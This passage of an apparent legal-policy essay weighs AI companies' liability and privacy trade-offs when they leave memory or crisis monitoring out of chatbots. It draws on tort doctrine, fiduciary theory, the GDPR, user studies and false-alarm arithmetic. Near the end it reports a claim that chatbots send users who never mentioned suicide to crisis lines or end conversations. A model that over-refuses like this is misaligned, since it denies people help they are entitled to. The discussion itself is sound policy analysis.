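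A design claim can be harder to defend against than a negligence claim for a company that did not know its product was dangerous. According to *Proximity-Driven Liability* (Smith, 2013), New York instructs jurors to decide whether a reasonable person who knew the product could injure someone would still have sold it in that condition, even if the manufacturer neither knew nor should have known of the danger. Under this rule, a company would not benefit from refusing to study whether its chatbot deepens delusions, because the jury would judge the design as though the company had done the study.

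The victim still has to describe an alternative design. For an assistant that treated a third mention of suicide as the first, the alternative might be the same assistant with short safety notes. A rival's product, or a prototype the company had finished and then shelved, would help show that the design was practical. Dropping memory at the last minute could therefore be worse for a company than never having built it.

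An alternative is inadequate if it creates as much danger as it removes. Drawing on the Raine family's complaint about memory, a company could defend leaving memory out by arguing that an assistant that remembered everything a lonely teenager confided would make him more dependent on it. That is a reasonable argument against remembering everything, but a weak one against keeping a brief note that he has mentioned suicide.

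A design claim also requires that the product contributed to the harm. If the woman buys ibuprofen without asking the assistant anything, the assistant's design didn't contribute to her injury, even if a different design might easily have prevented it. Companies have also raised other defenses. OpenAI argues that product liability law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is a service, and Apple defeated a design claim over missing detection by relying on Section 230. Section 230 should be less useful to a chatbot company, at least for the chatbot's own replies, because no other user posted them.

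Some scholars want courts to consider design even when the claim isn't about a product. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. A missing safeguard would then count against the company even without proof of what its executives knew.

### Warnings after the sale

A manufacturer may also have to warn customers about a danger that comes to light after they have bought the product. Smith sets out the Third Restatement's test, under which a reasonable seller would give a warning if:

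- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume they don't know of the risk
- it can get the warning to them and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

Lens (2014) reports in *Warning* that most states now impose some version of a duty to warn about a product after its sale. In *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company*, the Massachusetts court adopted the Restatement's test for this duty but found that the manufacturer had not owed a warning to the plaintiff, who lost four fingers to a snow blower. In New Jersey, constructive knowledge acquired after the sale can be enough to trigger the duty, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*.

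The Restatement's drafters worried about the cost of tracing buyers and monitoring products. Lens points out that a test based on cost favors large manufacturers, which can say that reaching all their customers would be too expensive. That excuse is much weaker for a chatbot company, which can show every user a notice at the next login. Smith argues more generally that the old reasons for limiting the duty disappear as sellers gain information about their products and access to the people using them.

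This duty covers dangers in the product. A company that learned that its assistant often recommends ibuprofen to people on blood thinners might have to warn users. The duty would not require it to tell a woman that her former boyfriend was threatening her in his chats. Removing memory does little to help a company avoid this duty, because the company can warn all users without remembering anything about them.

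Courts have been much more reluctant to make manufacturers update products they have already sold. Smith notes that such a duty might discourage companies from making products they can update remotely, which would be a form of capability avoidance. But he adds that the lack of remote updates might itself count as a design defect. He also thinks uncertainty about liability could push companies closer to their customers. If he is right, fear of lawsuits might lead some companies to monitor more.

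### Starting to help

None of these rules requires a bystander to begin a rescue, but someone who begins one may have to use reasonable care. Under section 323 of the Second Restatement, this duty applies to anyone who undertakes a service, paid or unpaid, that he should recognize as necessary for another person's safety. He is liable for physical harm if his carelessness increased the risk or if the other person suffered the harm because they relied on him. Section 324A applies similar rules when the victim is a third party, and adds liability for someone who takes over a duty that another person owed the victim.

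The US Supreme Court applied the idea in 1955 to a case in which a lighthouse's light went out and a tug's barge ran aground. The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, notice if it failed, and either repair it or warn people that it was out.

Because a company may be liable for providing a safety service carelessly, a cautious lawyer could advise against offering one at all. A company that offers to alert a user's mother when he seems suicidal may be liable for missing the signs, while a competitor that offers no alerts has made no such undertaking. Similarly, a manufacturer that voluntarily starts issuing product warnings may acquire a duty it didn't have before. Smith gives the related example of a company that voluntarily recalls a product and must then conduct the recall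 with reasonable care.

The rule should deter companies less than this suggests, because failing to help is usually not enough for liability. Suppose the mother used to phone her son every night and stops because she expects an alert. The company then halves its review team, and nobody reads his messages in time. He has lost the protection of her calls because she relied on the service, so there is a good case under section 324A. If she had never heard of the service, its failure would probably have left him no worse off than if it hadn't existed. The Tumbler Ridge victims did not know that OpenAI was reviewing the account, so they can hardly say they relied on the review. Jane Doe might have a better argument if OpenAI's reply to her report led her to put off other precautions.

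Because fault depends so much on whether users relied on the service, a company can reduce its risk by promising little and warning clearly that its alerts may fail. It could reduce the risk further by monitoring users without telling them, because nobody can rely on a service they don't know about. That would be bad for users, who would lose privacy without getting to decide whether they wanted the protection.

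The Restatement generally lets a rescuer stop helping if he doesn't leave the other person worse off than before he started. Under this rule, a company could be negligent if it removed memory without notice in April, after the woman with the blood thinner had come to rely on it, even though it would not have been negligent to leave memory out from the start.

Telling users about the change would usually solve the problem, as a warning about the broken light would have for the sailors. An email about "changes to personalization" probably wouldn't be enough. The assistant itself could tell her, the next time she asks about a drug, that it no longer has her earlier health information. Some users need more than notice. A man with dementia who relies on an assistant's reminders to take his pills may be unable to make other arrangements, so a careful company would give his family time to make them.

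### Lange's obligation to know

Under these rules, a company may ignore many dangers as long as it answers carefully and doesn't lead people to rely on help it won't give. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe more than this when people use their assistants over long periods. Lange thinks such developers are fiduciaries, like trustees, who must put the interests of the people who depend on them ahead of their own.

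The argument starts from the developer's power to decide how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes in a crisis. Those decisions can affect a user's mental health and judgment. Users can't inspect the training data or the monitoring systems, so they can't protect themselves against the developer's bad decisions. They also come to rely on the developer as they share more about themselves and get used to the assistant.

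Lange acknowledges that power over someone isn't enough to make a fiduciary, since employers have power over their employees but are not their fiduciaries. A fiduciary relationship depends on an undertaking to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. The undertaking need not be in a contract. In Lange's view, a developer makes it by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user, and a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel it.

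The strength of the undertaking depends on what the assistant is for, how much disclosure and personalization it invites, and how long its designers expect people to keep using it. Companion chatbots clearly qualify, as does a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted with personal information. When a separate deployer controls monitoring or updates, that deployer bears the corresponding duties.

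A developer might try to stay below the threshold by leaving out memory, since memory encourages disclosure and personalization. But the other two factors would still count. A chatbot marketed as a confidant for lonely people encourages them to rely on it even if it stores nothing about them from one day to the next.

Lange derives four duties from fiduciary law. The duty of loyalty forbids a developer to put its own interests ahead of users', such as by training an assistant to flatter people so that they keep chatting. The duty of candor requires it to disclose important facts, including changes to memory before they take effect. The duty of good faith limits the purposes for which it may alter an assistant that people already use. The duty of care requires it to make competent, informed decisions, and is the source of the obligation to know.

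Some harms build up too slowly for the user to notice. A man who becomes a little more convinced each week that strangers are following him may find every conversation helpful, while the developer could see the decline by looking at data from many users like him. Lange argues that a developer that could detect such a pattern and doesn't has breached its duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. Lange writes that a fiduciary can't discharge the duty "by remaining ignorant of what she *could* know". This standard goes much further than negligence law, which normally requires an injury that care would have prevented.

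Fiduciaries need to make only reasonable inquiries, but Lange doesn't trust developers to decide what is reasonable. Lange wants independent reviewers to check any claim that monitoring would cost too much. They should have access to the company's systems and cost estimates, and be free to publish what they find. Lange also proposes monitoring whole populations of users, setting thresholds that catch gradual decline as well as emergencies, and writing down in advance what staff will do about a worrying pattern.

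This kind of monitoring probably wouldn't help the woman with the blood thinner directly, because it looks for patterns across users. But it might reveal that the assistant keeps giving dangerous advice about painkillers, and the developer could then train it to ask about other medicines. Lange's obligation to know is therefore less intrusive than a duty to look out for each user, though Lange admits that it gives the developer more power to observe people.

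A developer could try to escape its duty of care by building a system that makes harmful patterns undetectable and calling it privacy. Lange considers this an evasion if the developer chose the design to avoid knowing what it ought to know, but accepts that a design chosen to protect privacy legitimately limits what the duty requires. Written protocols are supposed to let reviewers check why the developer chose the design. Lange leaves open how much monitoring a developer with good motives must give up for privacy.

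### Can the company's reasons decide the matter?

Companies seldom have only one reason for a decision. Imagine that three people vote to encrypt all conversations: a privacy engineer who wants to stop staff from reading them, a finance director who wants to spend less on reviewers, and a lawyer who is relieved that nobody will find evidence of danger. If the company would have chosen encryption even without the legal advantage, avoiding knowledge wasn't necessary to the decision, and it seems harsh to call the design an evasion. But the lawyer's reason might also have been enough without the engineer's. Then either reason would have led to encryption, and asking what the company would have done without the legal advantage doesn't settle which reason to judge it by.

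The lawyer's part is also hard to judge. A competent lawyer should tell a client that memory may bring new duties, so a memo with that warning proves very little. A memo in which the lawyer recommends removing memory so that the company won't discover who is in danger is far more damaging. Lawyers who know that reviewers might read their memos will learn to give privacy as the reason instead, and Lange's reviewers would then be checking good reasons, some of which were written for them to read.

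A deeper problem is that Lange's duty of care can treat identical designs differently because of their makers' motives. Suppose two companies offer the same encrypted assistant at the same price. One encrypts conversations because its founders care about privacy, the other because its founders fear lawsuits. Their users have the same privacy and face the same dangers, but only the second company has breached the duty. If a regulator ordered it to remove the encryption, its users would lose their privacy because of the founders' motive. If the company hired a new chief executive who sincerely believed in privacy and changed nothing, the breach might end without anyone becoming safer.

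Lange has a partial answer, because fiduciary law regularly condemns decisions that turn out well. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she secretly profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds. So it isn't absurd to blame one of the two companies and not the other. But while that blame is a reason to punish the company or replace its leaders, it is a poor reason to take away a design that serves its users well.

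Reviewers could instead apply Hellman's test, which ignores motive. They would ask how much privacy the design gives users, how much danger it leaves undetected, and whether another design would protect people with less loss of privacy, perhaps by detecting a crisis on the user's own phone. Motive would still be a useful warning sign, because a company's cost estimates deserve more skepticism if it secretly set out to avoid knowledge.

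The design can also provide hard-to-fake evidence of motive. A company that really wants to protect privacy should give up profitable uses of the data as well as burdensome ones. If it removes memory and monitoring but keeps every conversation for five years to train new models, it has done much more to avoid duties than to protect users' privacy from the company itself.

### Should technology companies be fiduciaries at all?

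Lange's proposal is a narrower version of an older one by the law professor Jack Balkin. Balkin (2015) proposed protecting digital privacy by making companies such as Facebook and Google "information fiduciaries", with duties toward users like those that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. By 2020, lawmakers were considering the idea in federal and state privacy bills, according to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020).

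The best-known critics of treating platforms as information fiduciaries are the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they doubt that the idea can cure the harms large platforms cause, and fear that it will make people complacent about the platforms' power. *Symposium*, a summary of the article, concentrates on Facebook. Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who often gain from what is bad for users. Facebook doesn't give people expert, individual advice as a doctor does, and it collects far more personal information than it needs to connect them. Most users don't understand what it collects, so they can't give informed consent. Above all, Khan and Pozen blame Facebook's business model and dominance, which a duty of loyalty would leave in place.

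Lange replies by limiting the account to assistants that people rely on over long periods. Lange recommends changes inside companies, such as separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who make decisions affecting users' welfare, and intends the account to accompany regulation and competition policy. Lange also warns that companies might adopt the recommended procedures for show.

The narrower scope addresses some of the objections well. An assistant that answers a question about a drug is giving individual advice, and it may need to know the user's prescriptions to do so safely. Its position is more like a doctor's than Facebook's. Informed consent remains a problem, since many ChatGPT users probably don't know which of its records remain when they turn memory off.

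Narrowing the proposal does not remove the conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the standard rule as described by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many American corporate disputes. This is less of an obstacle if the law imposes the duty to users, because directors must make their companies obey laws that reduce profits, such as limits on pollution. It is a serious obstacle if the duty is only moral. Lange holds that a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, keep the conflict from influencing its judgment if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither. Few boards would voluntarily stop training an assistant to hold users' attention if their revenue depended on it.

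No court had recognized an information fiduciary under the common law when Harold Feld wrote *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* for the LPE Project. Feld thought the idea was more valuable as a model for legislation than as a duty users could enforce in court. The same may be true of Lange's obligation to know. A court would struggle to award damages for ignorance that hurt nobody, but a legislature could require developers to look for harmful patterns and to let outsiders check their methods.

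## What would users lose if assistants had to remember and watch?

A law that made companies look for users in danger, or made assistants remember what users tell them, would protect some people but reduce everyone's privacy. In the invented example, 999,900 of a million users are in no serious danger, but monitoring would cover their conversations too. The strongest case for withholding these features starts with those users' privacy, because a record that a company never makes cannot leak, turn up in a divorce case or reach the police. People also tell a confidential listener things they would tell nobody else, and those who most need help may stop talking if they expect the listener to report them. If the software also raises thousands of false alarms to find a few dozen people in danger, a company that refuses to monitor may be serving its users well, even if it refused on its lawyers'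 advice.

### Europe's rule against keeping more than necessary

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimization. Under a related principle, storage limitation, the company may keep data that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires. To use health information, a company generally also needs the person's explicit consent or one of a few other specific grounds.

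Neither principle forbids memory, because both depend on what the information is for. A company whose assistant gives advice about medicines has a good reason to remember a user's prescription, but not what she said about her marriage. Safety can also be a purpose, and it justifies keeping a short note about signs of danger more easily than a complete transcript. New York's limit on what a chatbot may use about minors is cruder because it has no exception for safety. A company that leaves out memory can therefore sincerely cite data minimization, but it can't claim that the GDPR left it no choice.

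The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but assistants make mistakes in what they save. Loomba and Leong imagine that their user with the gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic. Similarly, if the woman on the blood thinner asked in April about her father's prescriptions, the assistant might confuse them with hers and decide that she had stopped taking the drug. She could then be worse off than with an assistant that remembered nothing and asked what medicines she takes.

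### What assistants already remember

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. A language model found personal health information in 21% of the conversations. It rated 3.6% as high-risk, usually because they mentioned a particular hospital or doctor, or a stigmatized condition such as addiction.

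ChatGPT had also saved 7,051 memories about 766 of these people. Zaman and Hoque searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages. In 95% of cases they found no request to save anything.

The researchers conclude that memory makes the privacy risks worse, but their figures only partly support this. The share of high-risk memories was 3.6%, almost the same as for conversations. They report health information in 41% of memories, but the same language model gave 82% of memories its lowest score, which was meant only for text without any personal health information, so the 41% is probably too high. But their software had removed names and places before the analysis, so the scores may understate how easily someone could identify these users.

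The study's examples are more convincing than its totals. ChatGPT recorded passing remarks as lasting facts, so a user who once asked about a cough was recorded as having a persistent cough. Anyone who later opened the account could read a list of these facts much faster than years of conversations. The study covers only ChatGPT's older memory system, which OpenAI had replaced as the default by September 2026.

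Saving information without being asked would also protect the woman on the blood thinner. She had no reason in March to tell the assistant to remember her prescription. An assistant that saved only what she asked it to would have respected her privacy more, but it might well have suggested ibuprofen in May.

A user might accept automatic memory if she could see what the assistant had saved and delete it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether she can. The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal details each. In June and July 2026, they posed as these people on free accounts and chatted with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. In the basic version of the test, the invented users never asked the assistants to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history, left the saved memory in place, and checked how many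 of the details each assistant had kept. ChatGPT had kept 81% and Claude 31%.

Users could see only part of what the products had saved. Asking about each detail in turn revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the details than the products' memory pages showed. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of what they had saved.

Finally, the researchers deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 27% of its answers to direct questions, and Copilot in 24%. Claude did so in 0.6% and Gemini never did. The test was small, with only two invented people, and some companies may need more than 48 hours to finish a deletion. But someone who deletes a secret presumably expects the assistant to stop repeating it at once. If users can't rely on the delete button, it is more reasonable for a company to leave memory out.

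Memory may also deepen a user's attachment to a chatbot, as the Raine family alleges. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzes 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions. It argues that memory gives the user and the chatbot a shared past, which makes the chatbot feel more like a person and harder to leave. Some users described giving up sleep and schoolwork.

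But forgetting upset these users too. One kept reminding a character of their history, and another copied old conversations into a new account to keep the same characters. The study can't show whether memory causes dependence, because it did not compare chatbots with and without memory, and people who post about their attachment to a chatbot are probably not typical users. The researchers also relied on a language model to guess which posts came from teenagers. They recommend letting users control what a companion remembers.

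### Would people stop asking for help?

Many people confide in a chatbot because no person is involved. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent worried that a hospital stay would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

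Some of what people confide to assistants would trigger a system that scans for threats. A respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* asks chatbots questions that would make people "think I'm dangerous". In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses her case to illustrate the dilemma. The report may have prevented a shooting, or led to the arrest of someone who was only venting to a machine.

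Cheon and colleagues also read 27 public documents from six American AI companies. None disclosed what specific facts would lead it to contact the police, or said whether it would tell the user afterward. A cautious user who doesn't know what triggers a report may avoid saying even things that no company would report.

Research on therapy suggests that this fear keeps some people from speaking openly. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70% of those who had hidden suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 26% of the young people surveyed cited doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts. For *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, Ghosh, Tack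 and colleagues (2026) ran online focus groups with 30 young adults who had recently had such thoughts. Mandatory-reporting laws had discouraged some of them from telling professionals.

Embarrassment may do more than fear of being reported to stop people from disclosing serious problems. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, more than a third of people with suicidal thoughts had kept them from their clinician. Among people who withheld these thoughts or another serious problem, such as abuse, about 70% said they were embarrassed. A chatbot relieves much of that embarrassment, but it might relieve less if users knew a stranger could read the conversation.

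There is less evidence about chatbots. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to confide. The option to delete conversations increased it most. One participant valued that option because being too honest about mental health could lead to a police visit. A user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study left a platform that asked for a face scan to check age. But nobody appears to have measured whether people confide less once they learn that a company reports some of its users.

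Many users might not change their behavior. Most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) took no steps to protect their privacy when a chatbot seemed empathetic. But some users may be relaxed only because they don't know who can read their chats. Christakis (2026) reports in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that every provider studied reserves the right to have people read conversations. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, a company that sells privacy products, only 25% of people knew that the government can subpoena AI chats. News of more arrests could change how freely people talk.

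Users at risk also seem less keen on intervention than other users. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. The researchers scored the rankings from −3 to +3, with positive scores favoring crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation. People without recent suicidal thoughts averaged +1.30, while those with two or more signs of high risk averaged +0.07, so the high-risk group was evenly divided, not opposed to intervention. Participants overall also rated it important for a chatbot to detect a crisis.

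Monitoring could cause as much harm as it prevents if it frightened enough people out of confiding in a chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in a million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If monitoring frightened 150 of those 1,500 into silence, and one in five of the 150 came to serious harm that confiding in the chatbot would have prevented, that would be 30 harms, as many as monitoring prevents in the invented example. Nobody knows whether the real figures are close to these, partly because nobody knows how often confiding in a chatbot prevents serious harm.

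People who stop confiding in one chatbot may also go somewhere worse. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that social media companies responded to regulatory pressure by restricting conversations about suicide, which pushed those conversations into places with less oversight and support.

### Ten thousand false alarms

The invented example ignored the cost of false alarms. In that example, 100 of a million users are in serious danger and the detector catches 60 of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else:

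1% × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

60 ÷ (60 + 9,999) = about 0.6% of alarms are true

The detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless users, but there are so many of them that only one alarm in 168 is about somebody in serious danger. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 16,700.

Limiting wrongful flags to even 1% of harmless users is hard, because the software checks each message and a user may send a thousand in a year. If it wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, at random, it would flag 63% of harmless users at least once that year. To keep that to 1%, it could make only about one mistake in 100,000 messages. In practice, mistakes would cluster around certain people, such as crime novelists, so the software would flag fewer users overall but some of them repeatedly.

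Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. If the chatbot just shows a crisis line number, a false alarm is a minor annoyance. It is more serious if an employee reads the conversation, and it could be disastrous if armed police come to the door. In the example, monitoring leaves society $25 million better off before counting the harm from false alarms. That gain would disappear if the average false alarm did more than about $2,500 of harm.

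Human review can make the worst mistakes much rarer. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms and recognize 54 of the 60 real cases. About 154 cases would go to the police or a family member, and 35% of them would be real. The other 9,899 harmless users would lose some privacy but would not get a visit. Real reviewers may do worse, since even trained clinicians struggle to predict violence.

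A detector is also better at identifying what people say than at predicting what they will do. If it looked for the 1,500 users per million who talk explicitly about suicide, and again caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Most of those 1,500 people will not die by suicide, but a crisis line may still help many of them.

These detection rates can't be checked against real ones because, as Cheon and colleagues note in reviewing earlier research, companies have largely not disclosed their systems' error rates. Laboratory tests give only a rough idea. Varadarajan and colleagues report that models respond appropriately to questions about suicide when the risk is very high or very low, but differ from experts' judgment at intermediate levels of risk. *Evaluating LLMs for Suicide Risk Detection* describes an earlier test on invented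 psychiatric cases, in which GPT models had mixed results in identifying imminent risk. Newer models may assess such cases better, but even a model that assessed every case correctly couldn't be sure what a person would do the following week.

In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a Future of Privacy Forum post, Wrigley and Hanson (2026) criticize state laws that require companies to detect suicidal users by "evidence-based" methods. They know of no highly accurate, widely validated method for predicting suicide outside a clinic, so companies must guess what regulators will accept. Models also miss indirect statements. In one test, a prompt mentioned wondering about death lately, and the model treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

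They add that detection conflicts with data minimization, because a company must analyze conversations closely and infer users' mental health from them. Some state privacy laws, such as Washington's, treat these inferences as protected health data.

The criticism is strongest against laws that require companies to predict suicide. Oregon's law comes close because it also requires companies to detect a user's intent. Most companion-chatbot laws require less, and the model in that test could have given a crisis line number without determining whether the remark was philosophical.

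### When the government orders a private search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so it does not normally stop a company from searching its own service. It can apply if the government makes a company search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required private railroads to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered these tests but found them reasonable because of the need for safety.

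If Congress ordered chatbot companies to scan every conversation for threats and send the results to the police, a defendant could argue that the government had searched private messages without a warrant or any suspicion. A court that agreed might exclude the messages from the trial, so the order could make it harder to convict some of the dangerous people it uncovered. The law on child abuse images largely avoids this problem because it doesn't make companies search. Federal appeals courts have relied on this when deciding that a company that scans voluntarily is not acting for the government.

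The government could reply that scanning, like the railroad tests, is a reasonable safety measure. That argument would be weaker if the results went to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and shared positive results with the police. The hospital wanted to push the women into treatment, but the Court found that the immediate purpose of the tests was to gather evidence for law enforcement. By this reasoning, a law that requires a chatbot to show suicidal users a crisis line is much easier to defend than one that sends their messages to the police. The state laws on companion chatbots are generally of the first kind.

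Chatbot conversations also have uncertain legal protection. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people can reasonably expect their emails to be private even though a company stores them. But an email provider only carries messages to other people, while a chatbot user writes to the company's own product, so the government might argue that she has voluntarily given her words to the company. Many users would find that argument strange, since they talk to a chatbot because it seems private.

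### Designs between watching everyone and forgetting everything

An assistant could keep its memory on the user's device. In the blood thinner example, the woman's phone would store the note from March and attach it to her question in May. If the model ran on the company's servers, the company would receive the note with her question but would not have to keep it. If the model were small enough to run on her phone, the company would not need to receive the note at all, though the answers would probably be worse.

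This design can detect dangers that appear in one person's history, such as a risky combination of drugs or a third mention of suicide in a week. It can't bring in a human reviewer or reveal that thousands of users are getting the same bad advice. Someone planning violence can also erase the record. The design would remove most of the legal worry that led the company in the blood-thinner example to drop memory, because a company that doesn't hold the notes is much less likely to have actual knowledge of their contents. The design might still fail Lange's test if the company chose it to avoid knowing, but the woman would get her warning either way.

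Users may need persuading about the value of processing data on their own devices. Of the nine controls that Kwesi and colleagues tested, it increased people's willingness to confide the least. Several participants misunderstood it, and one thought it was a way to continue a conversation on another device. Zaman and Hoque propose a simpler control that would let users choose which subjects an assistant may remember. The woman could then allow it to remember her prescriptions but nothing about her marriage.

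Aggregate monitoring gives the company totals across users, without names. Like the population monitoring that Lange proposes, it could reveal bad advice about painkillers, but the company couldn't use it to warn any particular person. Software would still have to process everyone's conversations, and the company would have to suppress small totals, since a count of one in a small town might identify somebody.

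Totals are also a poor way to detect rare dangers. In the false-alarm example, the detector raises 10,059 alarms a year. If the number of users in serious danger doubled from 100 to 200, the total would rise to only 10,118. Chance alone could easily move the count by 100, so the company would probably not notice. A company with 100 million users would be more likely to notice, because the same doubling would add about 5,900 alarms, while random variation is typically about 1,000. Aggregate monitoring therefore works best for the largest companies and the most common mistakes, and a small companion app could miss a serious deterioration.

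Emergency contacts, like those in OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, let users decide in advance who should hear about a crisis. The user consents to the alert, and a false alarm leads to a call from a worried relative instead of a visit from the police. Some evidence suggests that involving friends and family works better than recommending professionals. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend or relative were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, while suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The survey can't show that the suggestions caused the contact, since people with supportive families may be more likely both to get such suggestions and to reach out anyway.

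A contact can learn only about dangers the company's monitoring detects, so this design makes false alarms less harmful but no less frequent. It also doesn't help people who have nobody to name. In the same survey, 40% said they turned to AI partly because they had no one they trusted to talk to, and many others had chosen a chatbot to avoid worrying the people a contact feature would alert. An alert to the wrong person could endanger somebody with a violent partner.

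Emergency contacts also do little to protect people a user might attack. A user planning a murder has no reason to name a contact, and a friend who receives an alert may not know who the intended victim is. Even if Prosenjit Poddar had named a friend to receive alerts, somebody would still have had to warn Tatiana Tarasoff.

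## Should regulation penalize, accept or require the omission?

Emergency contacts and on-device memory can protect people without giving a company their private information, but companies need a reason to build them, which lawmakers could supply. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 point to six ways lawmakers could respond. They could accept the omission, leaving companies free to remember and notice as little as they like. They could make companies pay for harm from dangers they should have found, or protect companies that make reasonable efforts to find dangers and respond to them. They could also require basic protections in every assistant, make companies record why they withheld a capability, or make them tell users what the assistant will forget or miss.

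### Accepting the omission

Leaving out memory can itself be a safety measure. JCOTS, a commission of Virginia's legislature, made this case in August in *AI Chatbots* (2026). It recommends regulating all chatbots but suggests exempting some because of how they work, such as those that don't let users resume earlier conversations with retained memory. The emotional harms it describes, including dependence and delusions, come especially from long use, and users are less likely to become closely attached to an assistant that starts afresh each time.

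Exempting chatbots that keep no memory between chats wouldn't reduce users' privacy, and an inspector could check for memory in ten minutes by closing one chat, opening another and asking what the assistant remembers. But a complete exemption would also free the company from any duty to respond to a crisis, and a crisis can happen within a single chat. A pediatrician told Canadian MPs in November that chatbots had given detailed advice about taking large numbers of pills at once, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital safety bill* (2026). A chatbot can give such advice without any memory of earlier chats. Virginia could avoid the problem by exempting chatbots without memory only from rules about dependence. It would also have to decide whether a company should qualify if it stores every transcript for years but doesn't let users reopen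 them.

In a Transformer article, the law professor Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh ask lawmakers to consider shielding chatbot companies from liability, much as Section 230 shields websites. They argue that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from improving how they detect suicidal users. Companies instead refer people who never mentioned suicide to a crisis line, or end the conversation.

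Liability probably does make some companies timid. But an unconditional shield from liability would protect a company that refuses to monitor just as much as one that monitors, as Section 230 did for Apple. It would remove the legal risk of monitoring but not the expense.

### Paying for what the company should have known

MacCarthy (2025) proposes in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* that a company be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. Under this rule, a company whose assistant recommended ibuprofen without asking about other medicines would be as liable as a careless pharmacist, whether or not the assistant had memory. The rule doesn't reduce users' privacy, because the assistant only has to ask. But it doesn't protect someone whose danger is unrelated to the assistant's answers.

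The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, covers harmful design more generally. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, a developer whose system caused harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. Victims normally have to identify the alternative. Reversing the burden of proof makes sense for capability avoidance, since the company knows which designs it tested and shelved.

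Public Knowledge objects that lawsuits are a nuisance to OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, but could ruin a small team that releases a model for anyone to download. A duty to remember or monitor would suit such a team especially badly, because only the deployer sees the conversations. Yet the bill would make a deployer liable only for intentional misuse or for substantial changes that the developer hadn't authorized or anticipated. A deployer that switched off safety notes through the developer's settings could argue that it had done neither. Liability for a missing feature would work better if it fell on the company that controls the feature.

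Liability also relies on victims to learn what happened and find a lawyer, and a company can make that harder by keeping few records.

How much privacy users lose depends on how much the law expects the company to know. Lior expects that under a narrow duty, companies would let staff read only the conversations that software had flagged. That would be a decent compromise if companies had to run the software, but otherwise they could escape the duty by turning it off.

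### Protecting companies that look

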